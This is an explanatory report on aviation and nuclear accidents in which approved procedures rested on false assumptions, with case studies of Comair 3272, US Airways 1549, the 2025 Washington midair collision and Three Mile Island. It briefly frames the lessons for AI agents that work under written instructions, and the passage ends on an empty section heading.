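# Accidents That Happen While Procedures Are Followed Correctly: Lessons from Aviation and Nuclear Power for Deploying AI

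## What a procedure assumes and what it means to follow it correctly

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators do much of their work by following procedures. A procedure is a written, approved sequence of actions, with a condition for starting it and usually one for stopping. There are procedures for starting an engine, landing in fog and cooling a reactor after a pipe breaks. Each works only if certain assumptions about the equipment, the surroundings or the time available are true, whether or not anybody wrote them down. They usually are, but occasionally one is false, nobody notices in time, and an accident happens even though the pilots or operators followed the steps as written.

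Software can have the same problem. An automated vehicle carries out fixed responses to situations its designers imagined. An AI agent (a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools) often works under written instructions, which also rest on assumptions. Aviation and nuclear power are good fields for studying the problem because their investigators have published detailed reports for decades.

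### One line of a checklist

The most familiar kind of procedure is the checklist. Airline crews use two kinds, which *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) calls normal and non-normal. Pilots use a normal checklist at a set point in every flight to confirm that they have done the key steps of a routine they know by heart. A non-normal checklist guides them line by line through something they have mostly not memorised, such as the response to a hydraulic failure.

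*Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, 2016), a NASA guide for people who write procedures, examines a seemingly simple instruction to set the hydraulic pump switch to "on" before taxiing. Brakes and ground steering may need hydraulic pressure, so the instruction is meant to ensure that the crew can steer and stop.

The line's starting condition, "prior to taxi", is a moment in the flight that only stands in for a state of the aircraft. If hydraulic pressure is available only after engine start, for instance, the line assumes that the engines are already running.

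The procedure calls for moving a switch to "on." This assumes that the pump works, which the switch's position does not guarantee.

The line does not mention the expected result, which is pressure. Pressure takes time to build, so a crew that flips the switch and starts rolling immediately may have neither brakes nor steering. Barshi and colleagues would add a check that a particular value appears on a particular display. This would improve the procedure, though the crew would then rely partly on the sensor behind the display.

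The original line's stopping condition is that the switch has moved. With the check added, the line ends when the value appears, but there is still no instruction for what to do if it never does. A designer could specify a fixed wait, such as the 30 seconds after activating a pump mentioned in the guide, but any such number assumes the pump is working normally. Landing procedures handle this better because they require the crew to break off and go around if the aircraft is not stable on its approach by a set height, which is 1,000 feet in one of the guide's examples.

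A crew that followed the original line exactly, then started to taxi and found that they could not brake, would still have executed the procedure correctly. Correct execution means carrying out the steps of the procedure in force as written, whatever the result. The definition excludes the result because otherwise every accident would mean that the crew had done something wrong.

Barshi and colleagues have a pair of terms for the gap between doing a step and getting its effect. Verification makes sure that an action has been taken. Validation makes sure that the system is in the desired state, and it may have to come much later. A rising exhaust temperature verifies that an engine has started, but the pilots can validate that it is running properly only when all its readings have settled. (The guide calls the hydraulic pressure check a verification step. By its own later definition the check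 looks more like validation, which suggests how easily the two run together.)

### How designers handle assumptions

"Procedures assume a specific set of conditions", Barshi and colleagues write, and much of their advice is about identifying those conditions before a crew discovers them. They give designers seven questions to answer about any piece of equipment, some of which are about unwritten assumptions. Where does the system get its information, and what happens if that source fails? How long does it take to do its job, such as lowering and locking the landing gear of an ageing aircraft? When does its ordinary behaviour become dangerous? For example, if a main fuel tank leaks, will a system that tops it up automatically keep feeding it and lose the fuel?

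The guide also sets four requirements. A procedure must be correct, meaning that the crew gets the desired outcome if they follow it. It should be reliable, giving that outcome every time "under normal conditions". It should also be robust, so that it copes with minor variations the designers expected, and resilient, so that it copes with errors and with variations they did not expect. Barshi and colleagues treat correctness as all or nothing and the other three as matters of degree. Because reliability only covers normal conditions, a procedure can be correct and reliable by these definitions and still fail in abnormal conditions, even when everyone follows it correctly.

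Designers have several ways to make a procedure less dependent on an assumption:

- They can write the condition into the step. One rule in the guide has the crew switch on the anti-ice system if the outside air is between +2 and −24°C and there is visible moisture. The crew no longer has to assume anything about icing, though they do depend on the thermometer.
- They can remove the dependence altogether. ADS-B is a system by which aircraft broadcast their positions, and it does not work everywhere. A procedure can tell crews to switch it on regardless and never to rely on its traffic information, and then nobody needs to know where the coverage ends.
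- They can prepare for the assumption to fail, as when crews keep the jet engines spooled up during an approach in case they suddenly need power to go around.

Where conditions vary too much for any of this, the guide recommends a policy, a general guideline that leaves the choice to the pilot. Pilots also have to rely on policies when no procedure exists. *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994) recounts the case of the United Airlines DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic systems, and with them its flight controls, before the crash landing at Sioux City. When the captain asked his flight engineer for the procedure for controlling the aircraft, the engineer answered, "There is none". The crew improvised, and well over half of the passengers survived. A crew with a procedure that does not fit the situation may be in a more awkward position, because they risk blame whether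 they follow it or depart from it. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) calls this a double bind.

An assumption can also be true when a procedure is approved and become false later. Barshi and colleagues describe airlines that replace older Boeing 737s with newer models a few at a time, until the small differences add up and the unchanged procedures no longer work well. The guide's main protection against surprises is testing, first by the developers and then by line pilots who did not help write the procedure. The pilots test it in a full simulator, with routine and non-routine disturbances. This should catch many problems, but the testers still have to think of the disturbances, and according to the guide, nobody can write a procedure for a situation that nobody anticipated.

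### Which accidents belong to the class

An accident belongs in this report if the operators carried out the steps of a procedure as written, but the procedure relied on a false assumption. The responsible organisation must also have approved the procedure, and it must have been in force at the time.

All three are needed, because with hindsight almost any accident looks like a failed assumption. In Detroit in 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off without setting the flaps, and 156 people died. An assumption did fail, since the takeoff warning system should have alerted the pilots and did not. But the flaps were on the Taxi checklist, and Boorman recounts that the crew had skipped it. The omission was unintended, which makes it a slip, and the checklist would have worked if they had used it.

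An accident in Houston in 1996 is closer to the NASA example. The captain of a DC-9 passed over the checklist item that called for the hydraulic pumps to be on and at high flow. Neither the flaps nor the landing gear extended normally, and he landed with the gear up. Everyone got out safely. If he had set the pumps as required and the pressure had then failed while the gauge still read normal, the landing might have looked much the same from outside. It would have been a different kind of accident, though, and reminding crews to use the checklist would not have prevented another like it.

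Choosing the wrong procedure is a separate error, which Boorman lists among the known weaknesses of paper checklists. The aircraft signals one fault, and the crew carefully works through the page for another. The boundary is less clear when the instruments indicate the wrong procedure. The crew has then met the starting condition as far as anyone in the room can tell, but the assumption that those readings identify the fault is false. Such cases can belong, at least in part, to the class of accidents that happen while procedures are followed correctly.

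Deliberate violations are outside the scope of this report. Orlady (1990), in *Today's Professional Airline Pilot*, gives the usual reasons for them: the pilot thinks the procedure is wrong, thinks it is meant for average pilots, thinks his own method is as good, decides it is not worth the bother this time, or wants to defy management.

Real accidents rarely fit the test neatly, so it helps to grade them. A case is clean if the evidence supports all three parts of the test. It is partial if a false assumption mattered but the operators also departed from the procedure or other failures caused much of the harm. It is contested if investigators or other informed parties disagree about whether the operators followed the steps or whether the assumption was false.

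### What procedures have achieved

Procedures are still useful. Airline pilots often fly with colleagues they hardly know, and shared procedures let them work together. Degani and Wiener report a belief in the industry that a well-standardised airline could swap a pilot mid-flight and the flight would continue smoothly. In *Human Performance And Aviation Safety* (1989), Lauber, then a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), counted rigid adherence to standard procedures among the things that "build the foundation upon which everything else rests". Barshi and colleagues report that in one carefully evaluated case, procedures redesigned using their approach led to an 84% drop in observed errors by airline pilots.

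It is harder to say how much of aviation's long improvement in safety is due to procedures. In *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, Wiener (1993) credits a combination of measures, including training, standard procedures, checklists and warning systems, and adds that the accident rate then seemed to level off at around 0.3 per million flights. Accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground fell from 17 to 2 between two periods of the 1970s, and Orlady gives much of the credit to a device that warns of approaching terrain, which airlines were installing at the time. He saw little sign in those figures that crews were behaving any better. Still, even Dekker, one of the sharper critics of rule-following, grants that standardisation can play an important role in safety.

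### Why these accidents are hard to count

We cannot work out from the published tallies what share of accidents happen while procedures are followed correctly, mainly because the people who compiled the tallies were looking for something else.

The best-known tally of accidents involving deviation from procedure comes from a 1987 study of the causes of jet transport accidents by Les Lautman and Peter Gallimore of Boeing. According to the breakdown reproduced by Degani and Wiener, the study covered 93 accidents between 1977 and 1984 that destroyed the aircraft. Deviation from procedure was the leading crew-related factor, at 33%, ahead of inadequate cross-checking by the second pilot at 26%. Dekker cites the study as naming "pilot deviation from basic operational procedure" as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, but that number is probably too high. If the 33% is a share of accidents,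 it comes to about 31 of them, and "almost 100" looks like the size of the whole sample.

Dekker's objection would apply to either number. A list of accidents shows how often deviations come before accidents, but not how often they come before safe outcomes. If a third of uneventful flights also included a deviation, we could infer nothing about risk from the 33%. Dekker argues that deviations may be proportionally just as common before safe outcomes, and that aircraft mechanics, for example, routinely improvise when they lack the right tools, parts or time. A mechanic signs to confirm that the job is done, but a supervisor takes the signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure.

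This is a good objection to the statistic, but it does not show that deviations are harmless, and Dekker's paper has no count of deviations on ordinary flights to compare with the Boeing figure. There is also evidence in favour of following procedures that does not come from looking only at accidents. G. M. Bruggink, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation (1988), reports that in a 1987 Boeing study of 347 airlines and other operators, 16% had above-average rates of crew-caused accidents and accounted for over 80% of the total. The practices the study recommended from the better carriers emphasised standardisation and discipline. Well-managed airlines do many other things well too, so the comparison is some evidence for following procedures but cannot isolate the effect.

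The way investigators select and search their cases adds to the difficulty. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB studied 37 events chosen because investigators had already cited the crew. To estimate how many accidents electronic checklists would have prevented, Boorman and a colleague at Boeing searched accident databases with keywords that, he says, presupposed the types of checklist error they would find. They reviewed several hundred accidents, analysed 81 closely and estimated that the type of electronic checklist fitted to the Boeing 777 would have prevented about 15. The method was sensible for their question, but an accident in which the crew perfectly followed a checklist that was itself wrong would not have added to the total.

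According to Bruggink, official statements of cause tend to name whoever had the last chance to prevent the accident. He cites a table of 593 US airline and commuter accidents from 1970 to 1985, compiled by the staff of a federal commission. None of the accidents has the company listed as its primary cause. Since the company is responsible for its procedures, a badly written procedure would hardly ever appear as the primary cause in such a table.

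In one of his cases, in July 1983, a Sikorsky helicopter on a scheduled flight to the Isles of Scilly, off south-west England, descended gradually into a calm sea, and 20 of the 26 people aboard died. The captain meant to hold 250 feet by looking outside. The visibility seemed to be above the company's minimum of 900 metres, and company procedures did not require either pilot to keep watching the instruments in those conditions. But in haze, over flat water with no horizon, a pilot can wrongly believe he has enough visual cues to judge his height. An audio warning would have sounded below 250 feet if the landing gear had been up, but the crew had already lowered it.

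The official cause was that the captain did not notice and correct the descent, and insufficiently detailed company procedures were listed as a contributing factor. Bruggink remarks that it will always be a pilot-error accident in the statistics. The case partly meets the test above, because the captain did fail to hold his height, but the rules he was flying under also seem to have assumed that a pilot can see well enough in 900 metres of visibility.

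## Procedures used outside the conditions they were written for

Some procedures work in the conditions they were written for but fail when crews use them in other conditions. In one well-documented case, the pilots of a commuter flight left part of the aircraft's ice protection off, as their airline's rules required.

### Waiting for half an inch of ice

On 9 January 1997 Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop from Cincinnati, rolled almost upside down while descending towards Detroit and dived into a field near Monroe, Michigan. All 29 people aboard died. The fullest account is the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998).

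The EMB-120 sheds ice with deicing boots, rubber sheets fixed to the front edges of the wings and tail. Air from the engines inflates them for six seconds, cracking the ice so the airstream can carry it away. The boots then lie flat for 54 or 174 seconds, depending on the setting, before inflating again.

Generations of pilots learned not to switch on deicing boots too early, for fear of ice bridging. In theory, a thin layer of fresh ice might stretch over the inflating boot instead of cracking, then harden in that shape. The boot would keep inflating inside the shell without breaking it, while more ice built up on top. This may have been a real danger once. AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, describes early boots, in use from the 1930s, as having long, wide tubes that weak pumps filled slowly. Modern boots have short, narrow tubes that fill quickly with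 high-pressure air from the engines.

Comair's manual for the EMB-120 had pilots wait for about half an inch of ice before inflating the deicing boots, with a caution that inflating them too early could make further deicing in flight impossible. In training, the airline taught a range of a quarter to half an inch. Pilots who could not see the front of the wing well, or who were flying at night, were to treat a loss of 10 to 15 knots of airspeed as a good sign of ice.

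The rule made sense only if bridging was real, pilots could see the ice and judge its thickness, and ice thinner than half an inch was harmless.

Flight 3272 was descending through about 8,600 feet when the first officer called for the descent checklist. At the ice protection prompt, the crew turned on the windshield and propeller heating and confirmed that the sensors were heated. Comair's procedure was to turn those systems on before an aircraft entered icing conditions. The half-inch rule applied to the de-icing boots, so the crew left them off. According to the flight data, the aircraft's performance began to degrade as it passed 7,000 feet, about five minutes before the crew lost control.

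NASA later exposed a section of EMB-120 wing to similar conditions in an icing tunnel for five minutes at a time. The ice formed a coat like sandpaper, a quarter of an inch thick or less, sometimes with a half-inch ridge along the seams of the boot. The coat was partly translucent, and observers at the tunnel window often had trouble seeing it. A wing stalls, or abruptly loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The thin coat lowered the angle at which the wing stalled about as much as the three-inch, horn-shaped ice used in certification tests, and the loss of lift was often more sudden.

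During those five minutes, the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of ice building up. A crew applying the half-inch rule perfectly would have had no reason to activate the boots. The crew also could have learned little from the backup sign, a loss of airspeed, because air traffic control was already having them slow to 190 knots, then 170, then 150.

The autopilot was flying the aircraft at 3:54 pm when the crew set it to turn left, on a controller's instruction. The aircraft kept rolling beyond the bank the turn required, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to hold the roll back. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing force this took. With the autopilot engaged, the pilots could only have seen the wheel turned against the turn, by no more than 10 degrees until about eight seconds before the upset. The captain remarked on the low speed and the crew added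 power, but one engine delivered more than the other, which made the roll worse. When the bank passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. This removed its correction, and the aircraft rolled to about 140 degrees in less than two seconds.

The stall warning came too late because its designers had set it for a wing without ice. The warning shakes the control column when the wing meets the air at 10 degrees, which leaves a good margin if the wing stalls at 18. With thin, rough ice and a small ridge, this type of wing can stall at 5 or 6 degrees.

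### How the correction missed the crew

Between June 1989 and April 1995, EMB-120 crews had six similar incidents, none of them fatal. Near Elko, Nevada, in October 1994, the pilots checked the wings and propellers and saw no significant ice. Moments later, the stall warning went off during a turn on autopilot. The pilots had left the de-icing boots off because they did not think the ice was thick enough. Near Tallahassee in April 1995, a crew slowed from 180 to 140 knots with only a trace of ice visible, then switched on the boots and regained the lost speed.

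The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviewed these events after an ATR-72, another turboprop, crashed in icing conditions at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994. Its certification staff noted that none of the six crews had switched on the boots before the trouble began, and concluded that the aircraft was safe if crews used its equipment properly. But in a draft memo of January 1996, one FAA engineer pointed out that the crews had not thought the visible ice significant enough to warrant using the boots. He also doubted that the autopilot gave pilots time to react, or that the recommended 160 knots left enough margin above a stall. After flight 3272 crashed, the FAA told investigators that the draft did not represent its official position, but the evidence from the crash showed that the engineer was right on all of these points.

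In April 1996 Embraer revised its flight manual (revision 43) to have pilots switch on the de-icing boots at the first sign of ice. The change was meant to prevent further upsets and to spare pilots from having to judge how thick the ice was. The FAA reviewed the revision and the Brazilian authority approved it.

Comair received the revision in June and decided not to adopt it. The manager of its EMB-120 programme told investigators that the airline had trained pilots for years to beware of ice bridging, and that its staff believed the new procedure could be unsafe. Only two of the seven US airlines flying the EMB-120 had adopted the revision by the time of the accident.

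Comair was not careless. Its managers had attended the meetings about the six events, and some FAA specialists had at first resisted the change for the same reason. The old practice also had some merit, because the first inflation usually clears a thicker layer more cleanly. But evidence against bridging already existed. The British regulator had reported in 1995 that technical staff at the boot manufacturers did not believe it happened on turboprops with working boots. The only case pilots had described to the regulator's researchers involved a light piston-engined aircraft. In July 1996 the boot manufacturer B.F. Goodrich wrote to Embraer that ice left by an early inflation would thicken and come off in later ones. Still, the NTSB accepted that Comair did not have enough information before the accident to settle its concerns.

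The FAA could have made revision 43 legally binding by issuing an airworthiness directive, but it did not. Without a directive, an airline's procedures could differ from the manufacturer's if the FAA inspector assigned to the airline approved them. Comair's inspector received revision 43, but not the Embraer bulletin that explained the reasons for it, and he did not require the airline to adopt the revision.

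As a result, two approved procedures for the same switch contradicted each other. Comair kept a copy of Embraer's manual aboard each aircraft, but its pilots worked from the company manual and did not have their own copies of Embraer's. When they applied the half-inch rule, they were correctly following their airline's procedure.

### The boots and the airspeed

In its NTSB findings, the board states that the crew did not use the boots, "consistent with Comair's procedures", probably because they did not perceive much ice, if any. A few findings later it blames them for something else. Whether or not they saw ice, they should have recognised that flying at 150 knots in icing conditions with the flaps retracted could be unsafe, and accepting that speed contributed to the accident. (Flaps are panels that extend from the wing so that it can fly safely at lower speeds.)

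The board had reasons for this. The pilots had switched on the windshield and propeller heating, so they knew they might meet ice. Comair's usual technique at that stage of an approach was to fly at 170 knots with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a December 1995 company memo had set a minimum of 160 knots in icing. Extending the flaps would have let the pilots fly at the speed the controller had assigned with more margin.

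But it is hard to say which rule the crew broke. Comair had distributed the memo through pilots' mailboxes and a binder that it cleared after 30 days. A bulletin in October 1996 required 170 knots for holding, or for climbing on autopilot, in icing conditions, but gave no minimum for an approach. The reference card in the cockpit listed 147 knots for an aircraft of this weight with flaps up. Investigators interviewed 16 Comair EMB-120 pilots, including instructors. Some said 160 or 170 knots, while three put the flaps-up minimum below 150. The NTSB found that the airline's inadequate guidance contributed to the accident, and acknowledged that other Comair pilots would probably have accepted the same speed.

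The speed was dangerous mainly because of the ice. The published stall speed with flaps up was 114 knots, so 150 knots would have left a margin of 36 knots on a clean wing. Both of the crew's decisions therefore rested partly on the same false belief about the state of the wing. But accepting the speed departed from the airline's normal practice and affected the outcome, so the case counts as only partial under this report's grading. The board attributed the probable cause to the FAA's certification standards and its failure to ensure that airlines adopted the approved boot procedure and to require adequate minimum speeds.

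Switching on the boots would have restored at least some of the lost performance. The FAA's *Comair Flight 3272, N265CA*, a web page of lessons from the crash, says the NTSB stated that the accident would not have occurred if the new procedures had been mandatory. The NTSB's own report says only that the crew might have used the boots, "possibly precluding the accident". That caution seems justified, because in March 1998 the crew of another EMB-120, Westair flight 7233, had their boots running when their speed drifted down to 146 knots, and the aircraft rolled to about 63 degrees before they recovered. Some ice stays on a boot after each inflation, and more collects before the next.

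### What changed, and how slowly

Brazil's aviation authority, CTA, acted first. It required the EMB-120 manual to include the first-sign procedure by the end of July 1997 and the aircraft to have ice detectors by June 1998. In November 1997 the FAA and NASA held a workshop on ice bridging, where several manufacturers presented wind tunnel and flight tests. Nobody produced evidence that bridging was a problem on modern turbine aircraft. An FAA directive that took effect in January 1998 made the first-sign procedure compulsory for the EMB-120 in the United States and set a minimum speed of 160 knots in icing. The NTSB thought this was too low because flight 3272 had begun to go out of control at about 156 knots. Comair set its own minimum at 170 knots.

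In *EMB-120 Icing AD Doesn't Go Far Enough*, the pilots' union ALPA was still asking in 2001 for the autopilot to warn pilots before disconnecting and for the stall warning to come earlier when the ice protection was on. The FAA required a low-speed alarm for icing conditions that year, but it did not require a stall warning computer with new settings until a directive numbered 2007.

The procedure took longer to change for other aircraft. In 1999 the FAA proposed the first-sign procedure for 43 types of aircraft with de-icing boots, according to AeroSafety World, but it later withdrew the proposal for some of them, including the Cessna Citation 500 series. Cessna had flown two related models with artificial ice half an inch thick on the wings, and they had handled acceptably. The thin, rough ice that brought down flight 3272 was a different hazard that a test with thick ice shapes could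 easily miss.

In one of two Citation accidents that followed, a Citation 560 stalled on approach to Pueblo, Colorado, in February 2005, killing all eight people aboard. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) notes that the pilots had been trained to wait for a quarter to half an inch of ice before using the de-icing boots. Under a separate rule, they were supposed to use the boots if they saw any ice when configuring for landing, but they didn't use them. They also flew too slowly. The board searched its accident database and found no accident related to ice bridging.

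The second accident fits the class better than Comair's. In March 2007 the pilots of a Citation 500 air ambulance were landing at Beverly, Massachusetts. They had turned on the anti-ice systems before entering cloud, as the manual required, then looked at the wings, saw no ice and left the de-icing boots off. They crossed the trees near the runway 10 knots above their reference landing speed. The right wing then dropped without warning and struck the runway, breaking its main spar. Nobody was hurt. Someone who saw the aircraft on the ramp estimated that the ice was a sixteenth to an eighth of an inch thick. AeroSafety World reports that the NTSB found little fault with the flying and blamed Cessna's guidance and the FAA's failure to correct it.

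The FAA issued a certification rule for new designs in 2009. Its *Activation of Ice Protection* (2011) extended the idea to airlines flying aircraft of less than 60,000 pounds, and left crews little discretion over when to turn on the ice protection. Unless the aircraft has an approved ice detector, the crew must run the ice protection during climb, holding and approach whenever there is visible moisture and the outside air is at 5°C or colder. The manufacturer BAE Systems objected that its half-inch procedure had passed certification and was safe. The FAA agreed that the procedure was safe if crews detected the ice and acted on time, but pointed to accidents in which they had not.

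That was more than 14 years after flight 3272, and the rule covered only airlines. In a blog post that month, the trade publication AIN (2011) pointed out that some manufacturers were still advising pilots to wait for a quarter or half an inch of ice.

### US Airways 1549: a checklist for a higher altitude

A procedure can also assume there is enough time to carry it out. On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 that had just left LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River roughly three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people aboard survived.

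The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, turned to the checklist for a dual engine failure. In its 2010 report, the NTSB found that this was the most applicable checklist available and that using it followed company procedure. But Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew can glide for many minutes while trying to restart an engine. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it.

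On the cockpit recording, Skiles read out the best speed for relighting the engines, 300 knots, and added, "We don't have that." The checklist contained nothing better suited to the plane's altitude. Following it, he also attempted restarts that could not succeed because the birds had damaged the engines too badly.

Within seconds of the bird strike, Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. He did this out of order, as the step came later in the checklist than the crew ever reached. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit early improved the outcome because it secured the electrical supply and kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which protects against a stall. That protection was useful because Sullenberger had trouble holding his intended speed near the end of the flight.

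The checklist did not cause this accident. The captain's most valuable step was starting the auxiliary power unit, which he did out of order. The crew otherwise followed an approved procedure as far as time allowed, but they were too low for it to work. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. With such a checklist, a crew would depend less on the captain happening to think of the power unit.

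### Washington, 2025: a route with 75 feet to spare

Just before 9 pm on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was flying south along Route 4, a published route that follows the Potomac past the airport and has a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Jets landing on runway 33 cross the river's east bank just before touching down. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over that bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path, or less if the helicopter strayed towards the runway.

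Neither the route nor its ceiling could keep aircraft apart with a margin like that. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter crew twice reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it. The crew were flying in the dark with night-vision goggles, and other aircraft and city lights were in view. Visual separation depends on the pilot looking at the right aircraft and being able to keep track of it.

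The FAA had records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. In its 2026 final report, the NTSB began its statement of probable cause with the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review its data or act on earlier recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation.

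People also departed from the procedures that night, so this is only partly an example of an accident that happened while procedures were followed. The helicopter was at about 278 feet shortly before the collision, well above the ceiling. The NTSB listed the crew's ineffective visual separation as a cause. One controller had a heavy workload, handling both helicopters and airliners, and neither crew received a safety alert.

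However, altimeter error alone could account for the whole 75 feet of excess height. In tests on similar helicopters, investigators found that the pressure altimeters read some 80 to 130 feet below the true height in flight, so a pilot whose altimeter showed 200 feet could be flying at about 280 to 330 feet. The board faulted the Army for not making its crews aware of such errors.

### Who knew the limits

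In all three cases, the people doing the work could not tell where the procedure stopped being valid. Comair cautioned pilots about ice bridging without mentioning that the caution came from older de-icing boots. The US Airways crew did not learn that their checklist called for 300 knots until they reached that line. The helicopter pilots' chart showed the 200-foot ceiling but not the 75-foot gap above it. Designers of automated vehicles write down such limits in advance as an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

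Someone else usually had the information. Embraer had concluded by 1996 that pilots should not wait for ice to thicken, Airbus had chosen the altitude for its checklist, and the FAA had years of records of near misses over the Potomac. Only the US Airways crew found the limit in time to act on it, and they found it because their airspeed was on their display. The Comair pilots had no instrument that measured ice on the wing.

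## Procedures chosen on a wrong diagnosis

Unlike Comair's pilots, people handling an emergency usually have to work out which procedure applies, and they can choose the wrong one. Until the early 1980s, American nuclear plants used event-based emergency procedures. Operators first diagnosed which accident was happening, such as a broken pipe or a loss of electrical power, and then followed the procedure written for it. At the Three Mile Island 2 plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, operators misdiagnosed the accident for more than two hours, and the reactor never ran again.

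### A full gauge and a leaking reactor

In a reactor like Three Mile Island 2, pumps push water through the core, where the fuel is, and on to the steam generators. There it heats a separate supply of water through thin metal tubes, making steam that drives the turbine. The water in the reactor loop is far hotter than 100°C. It stays liquid because it is under about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it boils if the pressure falls far enough.

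A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure in the loop steady. A pipe connects the bottom of the tank to the loop, and the tank normally holds water with steam above it. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top opens, lets out some steam and closes again. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself. They judged how much water the loop held from the level in the pressurizer, which is a fair guide as long as the loop itself contains no steam.

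At about 4 am the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. With nothing to carry its heat away, the reactor water got hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. This stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept giving off heat, at first a few per cent of full power, so the core still needed water. The relief valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

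Steam kept escaping and the pressure kept falling. After about two minutes the emergency injection pumps started automatically and forced cold water into the loop. But the water already there was close to boiling at the lower pressure, and pockets of steam soon formed in it. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so it pushed water out of the loop and up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve. The gauge on the pressurizer was rising because the reactor was losing water, much as liquid climbs the neck of a shaken lemonade bottle when someone opens it and the contents escape.

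The operators had learned to fear a completely full pressurizer, called "going solid". Water barely compresses, so without a cushion of steam, a small change in temperature or flow can change the pressure sharply. When they saw the water level climb, they concluded that the injection pumps were putting in too much water. Less than five minutes into the accident, they stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction.

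The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve in the same line. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the loop's capacity, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on a local campaign group's website. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water, and the operators turned them off. The top of the core then boiled dry, and about half the core melted.

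### What the procedures told the operators

*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the injection running. But it did not accept that operator error was the fundamental cause, and gave the plant's procedures as one reason.

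The commission's staff reviewed 15 of the procedures. The pressurizer procedure forbade operators to fill the pressurizer completely, with no exception for emergencies. The procedure for a loss of coolant, the accident under way, required them to throttle the injection of cooling water however severe the accident was. Even a crew that diagnosed the accident correctly and opened the right procedure would have found an instruction to reduce the flow of water.

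The diagnosis depended on the same gauge. The loss-of-coolant procedure listed a falling pressurizer level as one sign of a leak. The level does fall when a pipe in the loop breaks, but it can rise when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. The operators therefore had little reason to open that procedure, and a clear rule prohibited the condition the gauge seemed to show.

The President's Commission attributes this gap to what engineers had chosen to study. They had worked hard on the sudden break of a huge pipe because it seemed the worst thing that could happen. Such a break develops so fast that equipment has to respond automatically. Small leaks are slower and more likely, and they leave more of the decisions to people. But the industry and its regulator had come to think that if they could control the large breaks, they didn't need to worry much about smaller ones.

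There is also good evidence on the other side. The pipe beyond the relief valve had a temperature sensor, and a plant procedure required operators to treat a reading of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open and to close the backup valve. The reading reached 285°F, but the operators discounted it because the relief valve or one near it had been leaking for some time and they were used to high readings. The pressure stayed low throughout, which is hard to explain if the loop has too much water. Two valves that should have let emergency water through to the steam generators were also shut, against the plant's rules, and nobody noticed for eight minutes.

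The commission thought that training had left even the senior operators unprepared for anything so confusing. It also wrote in its preface that the major cause of the accident was "inappropriate actions" by the people operating and supervising the plant. Both judgements seem fair. The operators were following two approved procedures when they cut back injection, and both procedures were based on the false assumption that the pressurizer level showed how much water the reactor had. But they departed from a third procedure when they left the backup valve open, so Three Mile Island is only a partial case of an accident that happened while procedures were followed correctly.

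### Davis-Besse and the warnings that went nowhere

Eighteen months earlier, operators at another plant had made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, also built by Babcock & Wilcox, lost the water supply to a steam generator. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stayed open. The pressurizer level climbed, and the operators turned off the emergency injection. They took about 20 minutes to recognise the leak and close the backup valve. The reactor was running at only about 9% power, so its core had much less heat to remove, and the fuel was not damaged. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, later defended the Pennsylvania crew in an article titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

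Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a memorandum that the operators had been wrong to turn off the injection, and that in other circumstances the result could be a very serious accident. He wanted the company to tell operators to keep injecting until the water in the loop was well below its boiling point. Others in the company worried that this would make crews fill the system completely with water. They had not settled the question by March 1979, and the company had sent out no new instructions.

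Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had reached a similar conclusion from calculations. He showed that during a small leak the pressurizer level could mislead operators about how much water they had, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in the spring of 1978. As with the EMB-120's de-icing boots, someone had identified the false assumption and a better rule before the accident. In both cases, the objection that delayed the new rule came from the belief behind the old procedure.

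### Watching the plant instead of naming the accident

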